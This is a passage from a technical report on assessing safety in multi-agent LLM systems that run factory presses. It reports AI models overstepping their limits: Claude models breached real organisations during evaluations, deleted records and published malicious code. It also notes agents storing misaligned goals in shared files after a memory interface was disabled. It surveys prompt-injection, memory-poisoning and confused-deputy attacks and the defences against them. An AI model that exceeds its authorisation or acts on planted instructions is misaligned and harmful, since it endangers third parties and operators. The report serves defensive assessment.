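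Zhou and colleagues found that a missing message is much easier to notice than a misleading one. Among failed runs with complete detection records, the share that went unnoticed at the time was 0% for lost or late evidence, 10% for replayed old messages, 26% for messages with changed meaning, and 76% for messages with part of the content missing. In one example, a message lost three required pieces of evidence but still had a valid format, and the checking agent accepted it.

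A checksum could have revealed many of these alterations, because the researchers made them after the sender wrote the message. A checksum would not reveal something the sender left out. If an agent shortens "power locked off, hydraulic pressure still present" to "power locked off", its software calculates a correct checksum for the shortened text.

### What an assessor should require of messages

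An assessor can't check every sentence that agents exchange, and most don't need checking. A wrong guess about the cause of a jam wastes time, but an error about isolation could lead to an injury. The developer should therefore list the claims that can lead to a physical action and apply three requirements to them.

Typed fields give each item in a message a fixed place and a fixed set of permitted values. A message about isolating a machine might contain the machine's name, its status, the source of the observation, the time it was made and the time it expires. The status could be "requested", "confirmed" or "removed". Ordinary software can then reject any message with a missing field or an expired time, including the partial messages that agents so often accepted.

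Typed fields don't guarantee that their content is true. The records agent could still enter "confirmed" where the log has "requested", and Shi and colleagues' argument suggests that other agents would trust a typed value more than a sentence expressing doubt. Where possible, software should copy the status directly from the log instead of having an agent fill it in.

Each claim should also include a reference to the original log entry or sensor reading that supports it, not to another agent's summary. Agents that repeat the claim must pass on the same reference. The software can then recognise that the report, the plan and the diagnosis all rest on one log entry, and count them as one source. A confidence score would be a weaker substitute, because a figure such as 0.8 doesn't show what is in doubt or how to settle it.

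The third requirement is to check again at the point of use. Just before a start test, software should read the position of the isolating switch directly. The equipment agent should not do this check, because the receiving agents in Gong and colleagues' study often had the correct evidence and followed the false message anyway. The action gate should also apply its normal rule to a press that the agents describe as isolated. If the rule allowed an exception for isolated presses, a single false message could switch off the protection.

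In one group of tasks that Zhou and colleagues ran, checking the evidence and fetching it again when it looked wrong raised the success rate from 56% to 100% for messages with missing content. This protection works only if the second reading avoids the original fault. It rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first handover in a chain, but none when the fault also affected the second reading. The assessor should therefore trace where the second reading comes from. If both readings pass through the same faulty network adapter, for example, they share a common cause of failure.

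In Zhou and colleagues' tests, fetching new evidence only when a check failed, rather than every time, avoided two network requests per normal run, or about 15% of the total in a chain. This makes sense for routine claims. For a restart, the plant should take the fresh reading every time, because a false claim can look normal and 40 extra readings a day add almost no traffic.

The assessor should ask for execution traces as well as final results, because a run can succeed despite poor checking, as some did in Cemri and colleagues' traces. With the second route in place, every run in one set of Zhou and colleagues' faulted runs succeeded, but in 97% of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence.

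## How errors persist in shared memory

A false entry in shared memory can mislead agents on jobs that start hours or weeks later, while a false message misleads the agents working on one job. Agents that read the entry later never saw the document or sensor reading it came from, so they have little reason to doubt it. Ordinary database techniques prevent some of these errors and make others easier to trace. They can't show that an entry is true, so a dangerous action should never depend on memory alone.

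### Four kinds of memory

Shared memory includes several kinds of store, which need different rules about who may write to them.

| Kind | In the plant | Who should be able to write | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working state | The steps completed so far in the repair of press 4 | The orchestrator's ordinary code | One job |
| Retrieved documents | The press maker's manual | An engineer who approves each new version; agents only read it | Until someone replaces it |
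| Summaries | A shortened maintenance log | The model that shortens the text, without deleting the original | Until the next summary |
| Long-term notes | "Press 4 jams when the feed roller wears" | The records agent for advice; only the sign-in panel and sensors for who is inside a press | Months or years |

The assessor should also look for unlisted memory stores. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that had misaligned goals and could save those goals in memory for later agents. When researchers disabled the memory interface, some of the agents used shared files instead. Any file that one agent can write to and another can read therefore counts as shared memory.

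### Entries that go out of date

An entry can become false between the time one agent writes it and the time another reads it, as with the 10:05 sign-out that a job read at 10:25. This error appears in the execution trace as a gap between the observation and the reading, during which an event occurred that should have changed the entry. In this example, the event might be a presence-sensor signal at 10:20 that never reached the log.

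An expiry time limits how many jobs a false entry can affect. Suppose the records agent wrongly notes that a hydraulic line serving all the presses has no pressure. The plant handles about eight jobs an hour, and for each one the software reads the note before telling technicians which fittings they can open. If nobody compares the note with the gauge for 12 hours, about 96 jobs use it. If the note expires after 15 minutes, only about two jobs use it before the software has to check again. A technician could still be injured during one of those jobs, and the action gate can't prevent this because the instructions go to a person, not a machine.

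Keeping the note current takes four checks an hour, or 96 a day instead of two. With an electronic gauge, this takes almost no effort. If a technician has to walk to the gauge and each trip takes five minutes, the checks take eight hours a day. The owner could reasonably allow a longer expiry for facts that change slowly and wouldn't hurt anyone if they were out of date, but should install an electronic gauge for this reading.

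As with messages, the new check has to use the original source, here the gauge, rather than a summary that repeats the note.

### Writes that collide

Suppose the list of people inside press 4 contains only Ana. The records agent adds Ben. At the same moment the diagnosis agent, working from the old copy, removes Ana and saves an empty list. If the store keeps only the last write, the list is empty while Ben is inside the press.

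*S-Bus* (2026) reproduced this silent overwriting in all 20 trials in which four agents wrote to the same entry at once. It also notes that common memory products, such as Letta and Mem0, assume that each entry has only one writer. In a trace, the overwriting appears as two writes based on the same version of an entry. The usual remedy is to require agents to specify which version each write is based on. If the entry has changed since that version, the store rejects the write and the agent must reread the entry.

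Version numbers don't help when two separate entries contradict each other. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial memory service from a company where some of them work. In all 90 cases where the service accepted two contradictory statements, it correctly marked the older one as outdated. But a duplicate filter had already rejected 206 of the 400 writes. Some of those rejections came from repetitive wording in the test, but contradictory statements can also look like duplicates. "Press 4 is empty" and "press 4 is occupied" differ by one word, so a filter like this could discard the correction and keep the error.

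The store also needs a rule for choosing between conflicting entries. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that repetition can be mistaken for evidence, so counting entries works no better than counting messages. For a press, the store should follow the gate's rule and give "occupied" precedence until the panel and the sensors both show otherwise.

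### What summaries leave out

When the text of a job grows too long for a model to read at once, the orchestrator has a model summarise it and continues from the summary. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), exact values and exceptions to general rules are among the first details lost. Safety instructions are often exceptions of this kind.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the software summarised the conversation. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the agent doesn't reliably follow the instruction even when it is still present.

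In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that summaries kept 81% in 44 real programming sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and inserted their instructions into long, unrelated texts, which probably explains much of the difference.

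For safety, the average of 81% matters less than which kinds of instructions were lost. The summaries in the real sessions lost 6% of the instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the details it needs to continue the task, which do not include the prohibitions. Repeated summaries make the loss worse. In a separate programming test with three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

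An assessor can find this failure by comparing the text before and after each summary and looking for later actions that break an instruction the summary left out. The orchestrator therefore has to keep the original text. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of instructions by having software store them separately and add them to every summary. This is sensible for ordinary instructions, but a rule such as "no restart before Ben signs out" belongs in the action gate.

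### Planted entries

An attacker can also exploit this persistence. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories through documents that an assistant read, without access to its memory. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of 200 intended to influence agents' actions, so the choice of model matters. The full attack, from planting a memory to getting the intended action in a later session, worked in up to 66% of agent tasks closely related to the planted memory.

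A team's memory can also make a false claim more convincing. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, gave one of three agents the goal of causing a particular wrong answer in a later task. That agent helped the team solve earlier tasks correctly and added the false claim to its contributions, which the system then stored as examples of success. The table shows how many answers changed from correct to the attacker's choice.

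| How the claim reached the team | Reasoning questions | Common misconceptions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker stated it directly | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| From memory, with the attacker absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| From memory, with the attacker drawing attention to it | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| The same, with a more selective memory system | 22.2% | 34.2% | 39.5% |

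The attacker had no special access to the memory, but it knew the later task in advance. The team resisted best on reasoning questions, where the other agents could work out the answer for themselves. An agent in the plant can't work out whether a press is empty, so the higher figures better indicate the risk there. An auditing agent gave only partial protection.

In other experiments, the effect of planted memories depended on the conditions. In *MemPoison* (2026), they shifted between 55% and 67% of answers across ten undefended agents, and entries from other agents or tools did more harm than users' own input. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that an attack on a medical-records agent succeeded 62% of the time when the agent's memory was empty but only 7% when it already held relevant correct records. The study used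 older models and a single pair of patient numbers, so the exact figures mean little. But the result suggests that a system is most exposed when its memory is new or its owner has just cleared it.

Testing for prompt injection within a single job isn't enough. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that agents who resisted an attack in one interaction could still be misled by content that returned in a later one. In a trace, a planted entry often looks like a general rule barely related to the job that stored it. It then appears in another job just before an agent changes its answer.

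How well the software blocks planted entries also depends on when it checks them. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first tested screening entries only when agents retrieved them. In that version, 21.6% of the honest agents' final outputs had drawn on planted memory and failed the task. Adding checks when agents wrote, shared and reused entries cut this to 0.1%, but the software also received feedback after each task on whether the answer was correct. Without that feedback the figure was 16.3%, a more realistic guide for a plant that has no answer key.

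### Protections and their limits

The main protections deal with different failures, so the plant needs several of them.

| Protection | What it does in the plant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source and time on every entry | Shows that a sign-out came from the panel at 10:05 | A forged or mistaken source misleads later checks |
| Write permissions | Let only the panel and sensors change who is inside a press | A permitted writer can still be wrong |
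| Expiry | Forces a new check of old entries | Some jobs may read a false entry before it expires |
| Versions with rollback | Reject writes based on an old copy and allow a return to an earlier state | A return to an earlier state also removes correct entries made since |
| Transactions, which group changes so that all succeed or all fail | Stop "repair finished" from appearing without "guard refitted" | Both entries can be false |
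| Trust labels | Stop text from a supplier's manual from justifying a restart by itself | Someone must decide when to trust the text |

### SAFEFLOW, a combined design

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these protections. The system gives every participant and piece of information a number, with lower numbers meaning more trust. Information starts with the number of its source. An agent may act on information that has the same number as its own. It may read information with a higher number but can't act on it until a verifier approves. It can't see information with a lower number, because the same scale also protects secrets.

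If the supplier's manual were at level 3 and the equipment agent at level 2, the agent could read in the manual that press 4 was empty but couldn't request a restart on that basis.

The system also logs each action as incomplete before starting it, then marks it complete when it succeeds. After a crash, it repeats only the incomplete actions. It keeps a map of which steps depend on which, so it can warn the agents affected by a failure and undo part of the work. Locks allow only one agent at a time to change a shared item, and urgent tasks go first.

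Li and colleagues tested ten models on 332 scenarios with misleading web pages, apps and desktop screens. Without SAFEFLOW, the models acted unsafely in 56% to 79% of the scenarios, and with it they never did. The share completed correctly rose from 5–31% to 92–99%. In 25 further scenarios, two to five agents competed for shared resources such as a document or a task list. The models completed 0 to 5 of these without SAFEFLOW and 15 to 25 with it.

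These are large improvements, but they don't show that the system would protect a press. The 332 scenarios used misleading screens, not false entries left by earlier jobs. Even on similar scenarios, zero failures in 332 is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 1%.

The verifier is a weak point because it is a language model. It checks whether information is harmless, relevant to the task, free of private data and traceable to its source, but it isn't required to check whether the information is true. "Press 4 is empty" could easily pass even if it were false. Restarts should therefore depend on the gate's fixed rule, which uses only the sensors and the panel, rather than on the verifier's judgement.

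Two other features would need changing in a factory. A single scale for trust and secrecy would hide a highly trusted sensor reading from ordinary agents until the verifier released it, so the plant should label the two separately. Repeating incomplete actions is also dangerous with machines, because if the software crashed after restarting the press but before updating the log, it would request the restart again.

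### Why deleting an entry is not enough

Suppose the owner discovers the false note about hydraulic pressure after 12 hours and deletes it. The 96 jobs have already used it, and technicians may have opened fittings under pressure. Restoring the database to its state from that morning can't undo a machine movement or an injury. The owner can limit the damage from some actions, for example by cancelling an order for parts or calling a technician back. To do this, the owner needs a trace that connects each tool call and instruction to the memory entries it was based on.

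Agents may copy an error from shared memory into summaries, plans and new notes. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for harmful content that a summary has changed and agents then reuse. A search for the original words might not find this content. Each entry should therefore list the entries it came from, so that software can find everything derived from a bad entry.

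An agent can't reliably report which of the entries it read influenced what it wrote. It is safer for the orchestrator to record every entry the agent read, although many correct entries will then need review when an error is found. If each of the 96 jobs wrote five entries, the owner would have 480 to review. Blocking those entries until someone has checked them is better than restoring an earlier version of the whole store, which might also erase the record that Ben has entered press 4.

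### What the assessor checks

An assessor can test all this with a harmless, easily recognised false entry. The test would be a small part of the wider fault-injection programme and should use a simulated press.

1. **Plant the entry.** The assessor stores a note that roller batch QX-7719 needs a two-hour warm-up. No such batch exists, so the number can't turn up by chance.
2. **See who reads it.** The assessor runs jobs that should have access to the note and jobs that shouldn't, and tries every way of reaching it. Margalit and colleagues found that an agent could fetch another group's entry directly by its identifier, although its permissions should have prevented this. The company fixed the fault the next day, and the service then refused all 36 forbidden requests in a repeat test.
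3. **Let the error spread.** The agents write summaries and plans that use the note. The assessor keeps a separate list of these, including any that mention the warm-up but not the batch number.
4. **Remove it.** The owner follows the normal clean-up procedure and names every derived entry. The assessor compares the owner's list with the separate one.
5. **Run the jobs again.** If a new plan still includes a two-hour warm-up, part of the error has survived.

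The fourth step is the hardest to pass. Margalit and colleagues traced 50 chains of four entries back to their origins, identifying the correct writer at every step. But their test software supplied the links between entries, whereas in the plant the orchestrator would have to record them. They also worked backwards from the last entry, while a clean-up has to work forwards from the bad entry and find every branch. They didn't test deletion.

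The assessor should finish by having the owner restore a backup made while the false note was still in memory. If the note returns and agents can use it, the clean-up procedure has to cover backups too.

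## Checking tool calls and the authority behind them

A false statement in a message or in memory causes harm only when somebody acts on it, and agents act through tool calls. An orchestrator can easily check which agent is making a call, but it is harder to establish whose request the agent is carrying out and whether text from a manual or a database has influenced that request. Short-lived credentials and a strict separation of instructions from data help a great deal with both problems, but they cannot verify physical conditions, such as whether a press is empty.

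### One tool call, step by step

The equipment agent first proposes a call that names a tool and its parameters, such as "restart, press 4, job 1183". The obvious error at this point is choosing the wrong target. For example, an operator writes "the press by the door", and the agent wrongly fills in press 5. The orchestrator then checks the parameters. It would reject press 9, because the plant has only six presses, but it accepts press 5 because that press exists. Developers can avoid this error by having ordinary code copy the machine number from a job record that the operator has confirmed, so that the agent never chooses it.

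Next, the software checks whether the equipment agent has permission to use the restart tool. It does, so the call goes ahead, even if an agent without that permission suggested it.

To execute the command, the press starts its hydraulic pump, releases the brake and engages the clutch. If the pump starts but the clutch fails, the press stands still under pressure. A tool that reports success as soon as the machine accepts the command would hide this failure, and the records agent would log the press as running. The tool should instead report what the machine's sensors show afterwards, and it should be able to report that only part of the work is done.

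The result of a tool call goes back to the agent as text, and the agent may obey it. For example, the press might return "Error 217: guard open. Bypass guard switch and restart." The manufacturer wrote that message for a trained technician standing beside the machine, but the agent may treat it as its next step. This can happen without an attacker. An error code alone would give the agent the same information without the instruction.

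The orchestrator may retry a request that times out, even though the request may have succeeded. If the request was an order for a feed roller, two retries could bring three rollers. If it was a restart command, the press may have started, jammed again and stopped, and a technician may be opening the guard when the second command arrives. Each request should therefore carry a number that the press's controller accepts only once, and the orchestrator should read the machine's state before retrying.

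### An agent that borrows another's authority

The planning agent is not allowed to restart machines, but it can ask the equipment agent, which is. Security engineers call the equipment agent a confused deputy in this case, because it uses its authority for a requester that has none. An attacker who gets an instruction into a supplier's manual only needs to mislead the planning agent, since the request then reaches the press through the equipment agent, which is authorized to make it.

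In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a system of six agents that analyses financial documents, using 14 types of attack and 50 malicious texts for each. Instructions hidden in the output of tools succeeded in 43% of attempts, and instructions in messages from another agent in 31%. They then limited each agent to the tools its role required. This blocked every attempt they observed to call a forbidden tool, but it didn't limit what an agent could ask other agents to do, and attacks through messages still succeeded 31% of the time.

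### Credentials that shrink with each handover

The remedy is to attach authority to the job instead of the agent. A credential is data that proves what its holder may do. For one restart in the plant, it could look like this:

| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The equipment agent's software, which must prove that it has a secret key | Another program using a stolen copy |
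| On behalf of | The operator who opened job 1183 | A restart that no person asked for |
| Action | Restart | Calibration strokes or changes of speed |
| Machine | Press 4 | A restart of press 5 by mistake |
| Job | 1183 | Use in a later job |
| Valid | 10:25 to 10:35 | Use after circumstances have changed |
| Number of uses | One | A second restart after a timeout |
| Passing on | Not allowed | Another agent acquiring the authority |

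Each handover should pass on less authority. The operator may restart any of the six presses throughout the shift, but opening job 1183 permits a restart of press 4 only, and only for that job. The orchestrator's ordinary code turns this permission into the credential above and gives it to the software that runs the equipment agent. The language model never receives the secret key, so no hidden instruction can make it reveal the key. The planner may assign tasks within the job but may not restart anything.

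If a false message leads the planner to request press 5, the call fails because no credential for press 5 exists. If the planner requests press 4 while a technician is inside, the credential is valid because it covers only who may make the request. Only the action gate, which checks whether the press may move at that moment, prevents the accident.

A permanent credential for six presses allows machine starts during 8,640 press-minutes a day (6 × 24 × 60). Forty ten-minute credentials reduce this exposure to at most 400 press-minutes, less than 5% of the original, and each credential stops working after its first use.

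### What NIST has published

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that companies are repeating old mistakes with agents. People give agents their passwords, so no one can tell from a log whether the person or the agent acted. Developers give agents keys that never expire and work for anyone who obtains them. They also grant broad access, which is riskier with agents than with people because an agent may try many unexpected ways to reach its goal.

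NIST wants each agent to have its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Much of the technology already exists. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, can provide short-lived credentials with a narrow scope. Its DPoP extension makes the sender prove that it holds a secret key, as in the first row of the table. A newer specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry authority along a chain of people and agents and reduce it at each delegation.

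The post draws on comments on an earlier concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). That paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). It consists mostly of questions, including how to give an agent no more access than it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The plant has a fairly good answer for restarts, because the job record identifies the machine in advance. A research agent that decides as it goes which databases to open would be much harder to restrict.

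NIST's first project will exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it won't help an owner whose supplier's agent sends messages into the plant. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series of posts in October. The project is due to end with a practice guide that includes example implementations. Assessors can draw good questions from this work, but it doesn't yet contain requirements to test an orchestrator against.

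### What the protocols leave to the orchestrator

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and, as Booth and colleagues explain, relies on OAuth for authorisation. Authorisation is optional in the protocol's 2025 versions, but a tool server that uses it must reject credentials issued for a different server and must not forward the ones it receives. This prevents one common form of the confused deputy. A server can also label its tools as read-only or safe to repeat, but under the protocol, developers should not rely on these labels unless they trust the server. NIST also notes MCP's warning about elicitation, which lets an agent ask a person for more input. Agents should not use it to collect sensitive information, because an agent that obtains somebody's password can impersonate them.

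Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that connects agents, each agent publishes a card that lists its skills and the kind of authentication it requires. In the 2025 versions, the receiving agent's software must authenticate every request, but it applies its own rules for what the caller may do.

A plant could follow both protocols correctly and still let the planner obtain a restart through the equipment agent. The protocols identify the two parties to a connection, but the orchestrator has to track the job, reduce authority at each handover, prevent a retry from repeating an action, and record which parts of a request came from an untrusted document.

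Authentication also gives no protection against persuasion. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) tested malicious prompts on an A2A system in which one agent coordinated several others. One prompt failed in all five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times extracted sensitive information in three of five trials. Five trials are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that an assessor should ask how many refused requests the orchestrator allows before it ends a job.

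### Instructions that cross from one agent to another

Paul and Nandy also tried defences against instructions that travel between agents. Signing each message and recording who had contributed to it cut the success rate of attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%. The size of this drop is surprising, because an agent misled by an attacker will still sign its bad message with a valid signature. The record of contributors may explain much of the drop. Filtering the text at every agent's boundary cut the success rate of attacks through tool output from 43% to 9.5%.

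Combining these measures with the limits on tools and a monitor for unusual communication cut the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2% and added about 0.2 seconds to a job that had taken 4.8 seconds. The exact figures call for some caution because the results for the four categories of attack average closer to 3% than 4.2%, the models date from 2024, and the researchers reported the worst result among three models. They also used a fixed set of texts, so an attacker who adapts to the defences would probably do better.

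An instruction can pass from one agent to another even if they never exchange messages. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), researchers planted an instruction in what one robot observed, and the other robot misbehaved in every run, though there were only five runs per condition. This happened because a single prompt to one language model contained both robots' observations. When an orchestrator combines several agents in one model call to save money, the assessor should treat them, for security purposes, as one agent with all of their permissions.

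### Separating the plan from the data

All the filters so far depend on recognising a bad instruction. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead prevents untrusted text from influencing the plan. It uses two language models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the tool calls. A quarantined model extracts values from documents and other untrusted text, but it can't call tools.

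The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter labels each extracted value with its source and who may read it. Developers can then add rules that use these labels, for example to block an email that would send private data to an outsider. A line hidden in a manual can change a value, but it can't add a step to the program.

This protection was designed for one agent, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* how it fails with several. They built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrating agent both kept to their plans. But the orchestrating agent put the summary into its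 message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

The researchers also prove that the problem is general for hierarchies of agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data. Some request will make an agent read that data and include it in an instruction to an agent below it. If there is no agent below, the data goes back to the agent above, which can include it in its next instruction. The proof assumes only that agents can carry out ordinary sequences of steps like these. Protecting each agent separately therefore can't guarantee that untrusted data never changes the system's plan.

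The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of sealed values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The notification agent's privileged model would receive only "send the enclosed text to the named person", and the summary would travel separately with its labels intact.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on five models with 949 attack cases each. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average, ranging from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the test, since adaptive attackers in other work have broken through every leading model examined. With a separate CaMeL in each agent, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, all of them through messages between agents. With multi-CaMeL, none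 succeeded. Zero successes in 949 cases is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4% on similar attacks, so the design itself is stronger evidence than the test result.

On 112 multi-step professional tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. If the plant had the same combined reduction with one of those models, about 28 more of its 200 daily jobs would go back to people. Completion rates fall partly because the privileged model has to write code for handling a tool's output before it has seen any. Developers therefore have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, which an assessor would want anyway.

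The loss may be worth accepting for the plant, because engineers can inspect a plan written as a program before it runs. But multi-CaMeL doesn't stop false data from determining which of the plan's existing steps run. If the program reads "if the press is empty, restart it", a false "empty" still leads to a restart request.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points to tasks that don't fit the approach because their steps are written in untrusted data. For example, if the task is "Follow the manual's procedure for clearing the jam", the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the manual. The plant could have an engineer approve the procedure and store it as trusted text, but a system that has to follow instructions in incoming emails doesn't have that option.

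*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual alternative, asking the user to approve the action, and notes that users tire of approving. It adds that defences of this type don't protect people from misleading text. An altered manual could lead an agent to give a technician dangerous advice without making any forbidden tool calls. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two ways information can leak past its labels.

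### When a tool reaches further than its operators believe

Credentials and plans restrict a tool only if its operators know what it can reach. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. In September, it published a fuller account and added a fourth incident.

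In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts stated which systems the exercise covered. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target because of the name and because the exercise network could reach it. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

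In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a package with harmful code to PyPI, the site where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic attributes these actions partly to the models, which disregarded evidence that the internet was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It also believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Both explanations matter to an assessor, but a plant owner can do much more about isolation than about how the models behave.

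Better instructions would have helped to some extent, but a prompt doesn't close a network connection. When researchers reran parts of the Opus 4.7 test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 mostly continued despite stronger evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Each incident involved a single Claude instance, so the incidents don't show how errors pass between agents. But the same mistake about which systems a tool can affect could easily happen in the plant. For example, engineers might test new agents on a simulated press while an old network setting still connects the restart tool to the real press 4. The agents could then restart the real press while behaving exactly as they should in a simulation.

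Records of what a tool can reach may be wrong as well. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have had internet access, and later found a set it had missed. An assessor should therefore test directly what each tool can reach, by trying to contact outside addresses from the computer that runs it and by trying its credentials on machines where they shouldn't work.

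### The assessor's table of tools

The assessor can then list every tool by what it can actually do. For the plant, the table might begin as follows.

| Tool | Worst effect | Can it be undone? | Who may call it | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the maintenance log | An outdated entry misleads the job | Yes, until somebody acts on it | All four agents | None |
| Add a note to the log | False advice misleads later jobs | Partly, since copies may survive | Records agent | None for advice |
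| Order a spare part | Wasted money, or the wrong part in a machine | Usually, until the part is fitted | Planning agent | A person, above a set price |
| Send a technician an instruction | Somebody opens a fitting under pressure | No, once the person has acted | Planning agent | A fresh gauge reading and a supervisor, for work on pressure or power |
| Stop a press | Lost production, provided that the stop also secures the ram | Yes, by a normal restart | Any agent or person | None |
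| Restart a press | A crushed technician | No | Equipment agent, with a credential for the job | The action gate, every time |
| Move a press one stroke for calibration | A crushed technician | No | No agent | A technician at the press, and the action gate |
| Change the gate's rule file | No protection on any press | The file can, an injury can't | No agent | The engineers' change procedure |

Of these entries, owners are most likely to underrate the instruction to a technician, because the software treats it as only a message. The gate can't intercept it, just as it can't intercept the false note about hydraulic pressure.

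If the last column listed "a person" in every row and each of the 200 daily jobs involved ten tool calls, somebody would have to make 2,000 decisions a day, or one every 43 seconds around the clock. NIST compares this with attacks that flood people with login requests until they approve one without looking. The owner should save human approval for cases where a person can check something the software can't, such as whether an unusual part is the right one. Sensor readings are a better way to tell whether press 4 is empty than asking a supervisor at a screen on the other side of the building.

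## Building the safety function and setting its target

The plant's owner can try to make the agents reliable enough to restart a press safely, or put a small action gate between them and the motor. The gate is the better choice because engineers can specify it, check it and estimate how often its hardware fails. It has to get its information from the machine, not from the agents, and it can't protect anyone from bad advice.

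### Better agents or a gate

Without a gate, the agents themselves would have to meet the limit of one unsafe restart in about 4.4 million requests. If one in 1,000 of their requests is now for an unsafe restart, that rate would have to fall by a factor of about 4,400. The owner would also have to show again, after every change of model or prompt, that the agents meet the limit.

With a gate, the agents' error rate does not have to fall, because the safety claim depends on a few sensors, a short program and a relay. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 likewise says that an architecture that tolerates a failure is preferable to improving only the quality of the AI.

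The owner should still improve the agents, but claim no credit for it in the safety calculation. Better agents cause fewer blocked restarts. Each blocked restart reduces production, and operators who see the gate stop a job several times a day will look for a way around it. Better agents also make fewer of the mistakes that a gate can't detect.

### Ways to supervise an AI

TR 5469 describes three designs, which engineers can use alone or together.

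| Design | How it works | In the plant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-up with switching | A monitor detects a dangerous condition and hands control to a simple function without AI, which may just cut the power | Opening the guard stops a press that the agents have started | The monitor has to react in time |
| Supervisor with limits | Ordinary software lets through only actions from a safe set | The action gate blocks a restart unless the press is empty | Limits that are too tight leave the AI with nothing useful to do |
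| Redundancy with voting | Several AI models do the same job and software combines their answers | Three agents review each restart request | The models may make the same mistake |

Control engineers call one form of switching the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, thoroughly checked controller as backup. A small decision program monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover it.

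For a press, the simple controller only has to cut the power and apply the brake. Timing is harder, because a heavy ram doesn't stop at once. If the press takes 0.3 seconds to stop and a hand moves at 2 metres a second, the sensor has to react while the hand is still at least 60 centimetres away. TR 5469 states more generally that a monitor must switch while the machine can still reach a safe state, allowing for its inertia.

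A furnace's cooling pump would need a more capable back-up, such as a controller that runs the pump at a fixed speed. The controller wastes energy but keeps the furnace from overheating, and engineers can verify it far more easily than a planner that adjusts the speed to save power.

TR 5469 allows the monitor itself to use AI, but the developer then has to justify how independent the monitor is from the system it watches. The report also warns that AI models often give wrong answers with high confidence. A monitor that steps in only when the agents report low confidence would miss many of their errors.

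### Calculating the target

The limit applies to the whole restart function, from the sensors to the relay that cuts the power. The calculation takes four steps.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe restarts allowed per hour | 1 ÷ (300 × 8,760 hours) | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Unsafe restarts allowed per request | 1 ÷ (300 × 14,600 requests) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Unsafe requests reaching the gate each year | 14,600 ÷ 1,000 | 14.6 |
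| Share of these the gate may wrongly allow | 1 ÷ (300 × 14.6) | 2.3 in 10,000 |

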